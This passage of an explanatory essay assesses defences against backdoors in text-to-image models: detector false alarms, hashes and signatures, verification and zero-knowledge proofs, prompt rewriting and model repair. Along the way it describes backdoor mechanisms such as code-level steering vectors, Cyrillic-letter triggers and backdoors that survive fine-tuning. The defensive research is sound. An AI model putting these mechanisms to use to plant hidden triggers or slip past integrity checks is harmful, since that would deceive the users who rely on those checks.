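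Nobody knows the true base rate. It could be much higher if the trigger is a common phrase, or if the prompts come from an account someone already suspects. It is zero for a model with no backdoor, so every alarm there is false. Since most downloaded models are presumably clean, one alarm is very weak evidence that a model has a backdoor.

A second check on flagged prompts would help. If it also caught 98% of triggers and wrongly flagged 2% of clean prompts, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, about one in 43 prompts flagged by both would contain a trigger. But both detectors may well misclassify the same unusual prompts, which would make the improvement smaller. Repeated alarms on the same phrase, such as fifty flagged prompts that all contain "beautiful cat", are worth investigating, but a detector that wrongly flags a harmless phrase will also do so every time.

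### When flagged prompts are refused

If a service refuses every flagged prompt, each false alarm is a deviation from the benign model, which would have drawn the picture. Suppose a test on 10,000 clean prompts shows, with 95% confidence, that the suspect model deviates on at most 0.03% of clean prompts. Adding a detector with a 2% false alarm rate raises that limit to about 2.03% for the whole service.

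A service that handles a million prompts a day would refuse about 20,000 clean ones to stop about 10 triggered ones. A user who writes 50 prompts a day would have a 64% chance of at least one wrongful refusal each day, if false alarms were independent. If human reviewers checked the alarms instead, they would need about 167 hours a day at 30 seconds per alarm. A service could also ask users to reword flagged prompts, which is less annoying than a refusal but gives someone who knows the trigger another attempt.

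The refusals would probably fall unevenly across users. Detectors such as SET and NDDL may flag more prompts from people whose requests are rare in the benign sample the detectors learned from. If 1% of a service's prompts were in Polish and the detector wrongly flagged 20% of those and 2% of the rest, the overall false alarm rate would be about 2.2%. That average would look acceptable despite the much higher rate for Polish prompts.

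## Can origin checks or cleaning replace testing?

A defender can certify that a suspect model behaves exactly like a trusted one only if their files are identical. Identical files run by the same software compute the same function, so they agree on every prompt, including triggered prompts that no tester would think to try. If the file doesn't match a trusted one, a defender can ask for proof of how it was made, or try to clean it without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

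### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the common standard SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file gives a different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, and two different files would match by accident about once in $10^{77}$ comparisons. If a developer publishes the hash of a four-gigabyte model, anyone who gets a copy elsewhere can compute its hash in under a minute and compare the two.

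However, even a harmless change to a model file changes its hash. For example, many users convert weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers to save memory, which barely changes the pictures but changes the hash completely. A different hash is therefore weak evidence of tampering, although a matching hash is still strong evidence that two files are the same.

An attacker who can replace a model on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it. Developers can guard against this by signing the hash with a secret key, so that users can check it with a public key they already trust. The signature shows that someone with the key approved this exact file, but not that the file is benign. Attackers can sign their own models, and an honest developer can sign a fine-tuned model without knowing that its base had a backdoor.

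Customers of an online service can't hash the model because they don't have its file. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier method, TVN, in which the customer asks the model's official owner for a special prompt and uses it to test the service. The test gives evidence about which model is running but, unlike a hash, can't prove the model's identity.

### Must the check include the code?

A weights file is only a list of numbers, and separate code determines what the computer does with them. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, put the backdoor in that code. Their version adds a fixed vector $s$ to the text encoder's internal representation $\phi(y)$ of the prompt:

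$$\tilde\phi(y)=\phi(y)+T(y)\,s.$$

$T(y)$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and practically 0 otherwise, so the backdoored model generates the same images as the original on clean prompts. As with the new-word personalisation attack, no test on clean prompts could reveal the backdoor.

Briglia and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, using a Cyrillic "o" in the word "of" as the trigger. In one test, the backdoor was meant to produce violent images. When the models were given MS-COCO captions without the trigger, a vision-language model detected violence in at most 0.1% of the images. With the trigger, the share rose to 27.0%, 52.4% and 91.4%, respectively.

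In this implementation, the vector is saved as an extra entry in the weights file, so the file's hash would change. But an attacker could put the vector in the code instead, which would leave the weights file identical to the trusted one. The check therefore has to cover the code as well as the weights. It should also cover everything else that affects the picture, such as the dictionary used to split up prompts, the sampler and the random number generator.

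A simpler precaution is to run verified weights with code from a trusted source. Hugging Face's software library asks for permission before running code supplied with a model, but Briglia and colleagues note that models from Microsoft and other large organisations also require it, so users have little reason to treat the request as a warning.

Reading the code is unlikely to be enough to find a backdoor. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored code file for each of two models and asked which version they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored file for one model and ten for the other, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them that there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One reviewer found it in one model, and nobody found it in the other. Fourteen people are too few to estimate a detection rate. With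 the official hashes, the reviewers could have identified both altered files in seconds without understanding the code.

### Can a proof cover every prompt?

A defender whose file differs from the trusted one might still hope to prove that the two models behave alike. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts testing, which checks single inputs, with formal verification, which proves that a property $\psi$ holds for every input in a set $\mathcal X$:

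$$\forall x\in\mathcal X,\quad \psi(f(x)).$$

The verifier searches for a counterexample and either finds one or proves that none exists. Here $f$ would run the tested model and the reference model on the same input, and $\psi$ would require their images to differ by less than a tolerance. If the input set $\mathcal X$ included every prompt and seed, a proof would rule out any backdoor that changes an image by more than the tolerance, unless the reference model had the same backdoor. A counterexample might reveal the trigger.

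Researchers have studied equivalence between neural networks, for instance in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), but full-size image generators are much harder to verify. Even for very simple networks, deciding which outputs are possible is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The most widely studied property concerns only small changes to one input of a classifier. A proof that two text-to-image models are equivalent would have to cover every prompt and seed and track every difference between the models through about 50 denoising steps.

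Verification can handle large models if the question is narrower. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) presents Emerge, a tool that proves two programs implement the same language model. It took 11 seconds for a version of GPT-2 with 70 million parameters and 350 seconds for a version of Mistral with 12 billion. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has about 1 billion parameters, so size alone shouldn't be an obstacle.

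A tool like Emerge could check that a faster copy of the model code does the same thing as the official code. The proof should fail if the copy contains an architectural backdoor. But Emerge compares implementations of one model, not separately trained sets of weights, so it can't certify that a fine-tuned model behaves like its base. It is unclear whether anyone has formally verified a complete text-to-image model using either kind of comparison.

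### Proving how someone trained the model

A trainer could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they followed an agreed procedure without revealing their private data. The training algorithm has to be public. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), most early proofs of training covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees.

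*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training a model is much harder to prove than a single use of it, because training takes a long time, often uses random numbers, and builds each step on the last. In ZkAudit, one system in this survey, the trainer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can later request the result of a chosen calculation on the data. For a text-to-image model, the auditor might ask how many captions fit their pictures poorly.

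Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, consider zero-knowledge proofs usually too slow. They cite a system that needs less than a second per training update for 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model with a billion parameters could need up to 100 seconds per update, or about 19 months for 500,000 updates. Their own method is cheaper because it checks only a sample of the updates:

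1. Before and after each update, compute a fingerprint of the weights by projecting each weight matrix onto a few fixed directions and hashing the result.
2. Hash the training data for that update and the other numbers that training carries forward.
3. Sign these records and link each one to the record before it, so that nobody can change an earlier one unnoticed.
4. Repeat a random 1% of the updates and check that the results match the records.

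For a language model with 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. Liu and Sharma detected nearly all data tampering at levels that earlier research had found were enough to poison a model. They tested only language models, and their practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the program that signs the records.

Checking 1% of updates should work well against attacks that take many dishonest steps. If each step has a 1% chance of being checked, the probability of missing all $k$ dishonest ones is $0.99^k$, which is about 5% for 300 steps and almost zero for the 8,000 that Lin and colleagues used for BadT2I. EvilEdit, however, changes the model in a single edit. If checking updates were the only way to detect that edit, it would be missed about 99% of the time.

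An accurate record can also describe harmful training. If the trainer declares poisoned data, the certificate is valid but the model still has a backdoor. Someone must therefore inspect the data, but a trigger such as "I like this photo" wouldn't look suspicious by itself. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier has the trusted initial state. For a fine-tuned model, this means a base model already known to be benign.

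The random numbers need checking too. A proof that covers just the algorithm and data would accept the random-features backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues, which changes only the random numbers. They suggest three remedies:

- The verifier supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that they drew the numbers correctly.
- Several servers generate the numbers together, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

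Diffusion training needs many random numbers, because it draws new noise and a new denoising step for each training example. A verifier could supply one seed and require the trainer to derive all the random numbers from it. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verified training suits only customers who rent just computing power. If the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the data and method, there is no agreed procedure to check.

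### Proving which model made a picture

A proof of inference would let a customer verify that a particular model generated a particular image. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes a system that supports 61 common neural network operations and every model in an industry benchmark suite. *ZK-WAGON* (2025) applies such proofs to image generators, including a diffusion model, but covers only selected layers, so a backdoor in the remaining layers would be outside the proof.

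Computation time is a serious obstacle. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates that a proof for a language model the size of LLaMA-2 takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. An image made in 50 steps usually requires 100 runs of the denoiser, two for each step, and a full proof would have to cover them all. A verifier who has the weights can instead generate the image again from the same seed and compare the two images, which takes less computation.

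Even a complete proof would show only which model made the image. A triggered image from a backdoored model can come with a valid proof, so the customer still needs a reason to trust that model. It is unclear whether anyone has produced a proof of a text-to-image model's full training run, or of its image generation with a practical amount of computation.

### Changing the prompt

A defender who can't establish a model's origin can try to disable any backdoor without looking for it. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* does this by altering each prompt before it reaches the model. The defense replaces characters that resemble Latin letters, swaps some words for synonyms or translations ("white cat" might become "white gato"), and then makes small spelling changes. These are the results on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with FID measured on 3,000 benign captions of faces.

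| Attack and trigger | Success before | Success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, either of two characters | 100% | 0% | 41.36 | 31.25 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.92 | 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.67 | 26.12 |
| New-word personalisation, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 37.97 | 31.13 |
| New-word personalisation, "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.85 | 31.07 |

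The method completely stopped the Rickrolling and personalisation attacks but left more than a quarter of VillanDiffusion's triggers working. When Lin and colleagues only replaced words with synonyms, the personalisation attack still succeeded 40% of the time, so the spelling changes may be important. Neither change should do much against a trigger based on meaning, because the program is designed to preserve the prompt's meaning.

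FID improved in every case, which is surprising because the defence adds spelling mistakes to prompts. The altered prompts may have produced a more varied pool of faces. FID also doesn't measure whether "white gato" still produces a white cat. The character replacement could also badly damage Russian prompts, since it turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones.

### Removing the backdoor from the picture or the model

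Spatial attention unlearning, by Jha and colleagues, requires the defender to know the trigger. It compares the half-finished images from clean and triggered prompts, finds the regions the trigger affects, and blends in the clean version there. It removed the patch added by a BadT2I backdoor from every one of just over 100 test images. By the $3/n$ rule, up to about 3% of triggered images could still contain the patch. The method was only partly effective against a backdoor that makes images black and white, because that change covers the whole picture.

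Jha and colleagues compared spatial attention unlearning with two other methods on the patch backdoor. Fine-tuning on the original images removed the patch in 97% of tests, but a defender rarely has those images. Erasing the trigger as a concept removed the patch in only 20%. On CLIP-IQA, an image quality score where higher is better, the backdoored model scored 0.65, compared with 0.70 after spatial attention unlearning, 0.67 after fine-tuning and 0.58 after concept erasure. This score doesn't measure whether the images match those of the original model. If the defender knows the trigger, deleting it from the prompt is often easier than cleaning the model.

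*Backdoor Sentinel* describes a repair that doesn't need the trigger, although its detector must first flag a suspicious prompt. A language model writes 100 variants that keep the prompt's original wording, and a reference model generates a clean image for each. The reference model only has to behave normally on that prompt. The defender then trains the suspect model towards the clean images and away from its own triggered ones, using only the denoising steps where the detector found a disturbance. The FID scores in these results compare images from clean prompts directly with those of a clean reference model.

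| Attack | Success before | Success after | Clean FID before | Clean FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | 100% | 0% | 39.27 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% | 0% | 41.19 | 46.62 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.28 | 44.36 |
| DreamBooth personalisation | 92.9% | 2% | 54.80 | 35.11 |

The average clean FID hardly changed, but only because the badly damaged DreamBooth model improved so much. For the other three attacks, the repair moved the model further from the reference.

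Simpler repairs did worse. Training on the clean pictures alone, without pushing the model away from the triggered ones, left an average attack success rate of 39.2%. UCE, a method that edits cross-attention weights to erase a concept, left 23.2% and raised the average clean FID from 42.89 to 90.21. It nearly eliminated the EvilEdit backdoor, which turns a "beautiful dog" into a zebra, but only by giving "beautiful dog" the meaning of an empty prompt, so the model no longer drew a dog for that phrase either.

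Ordinary fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor. It doesn't alter the trigger check in an architectural backdoor, because that check has no trainable parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs and doesn't change under gradient descent, so any backdoor in it would survive unlimited fine-tuning. A user would probably notice that such a model can't learn anything new, but an attacker might protect only the part that contains the backdoor.

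### Adding noise to the input

For classifiers, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input:

$$\bar h(x)=\mathbb{E}_\delta\,[h(x+\delta)].$$

If the noise $\delta$ is much larger than the change the trigger makes to the input, the original and triggered inputs get nearly the same average answer. This protects even a maliciously designed model, but more noise makes the answers less accurate. The defender also has to know roughly how large a change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and enough noise to stop it might make the model useless. For this defense, Goldwasser and colleagues give a theorem but no measurements of how much of a real backdoor remains.

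The method doesn't transfer easily to text-to-image models because it relies on averaging outputs, which works for a classifier's scores but turns ten pictures of dogs into a blur. A defender could instead add noise to the text embedding and generate a single picture, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

### What should a cleaned model match?

Any repair that changes the weights also changes the file's hash, and most of these repairs make clean images differ from the original model's. *Backdoor Sentinel* shows this trade-off between removing a backdoor and preserving clean images for the BadT2I sentence trigger, using a version of its repair that trains on all denoising steps.

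| Training steps | Attack success | Clean FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.19 |
| 50 | 41.8% | 44.73 |
| 100 | 5.2% | 46.96 |
| 200 | 0.3% | 50.62 |

A defender seeking the closest match on clean prompts would choose the model with the working backdoor. Changing the prompts instead of the model leaves the model's hash intact, but the service as a whole may then draw a different picture for almost every request. Either change invalidates earlier tests of clean behaviour, so the defender should clean first and then test the result.

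A defender who has the original model can usually just use it. Cleaning makes more sense if the suspect model has something the original lacks, such as a style that a company paid to develop. *Backdoor Sentinel* gives this reason for repairing a model instead of replacing it. But in that case, as with a LoRA, the original is the wrong reference. The right reference is the same fine-tuned model without the backdoor, and a defender who had that could use it instead of cleaning the suspect model.
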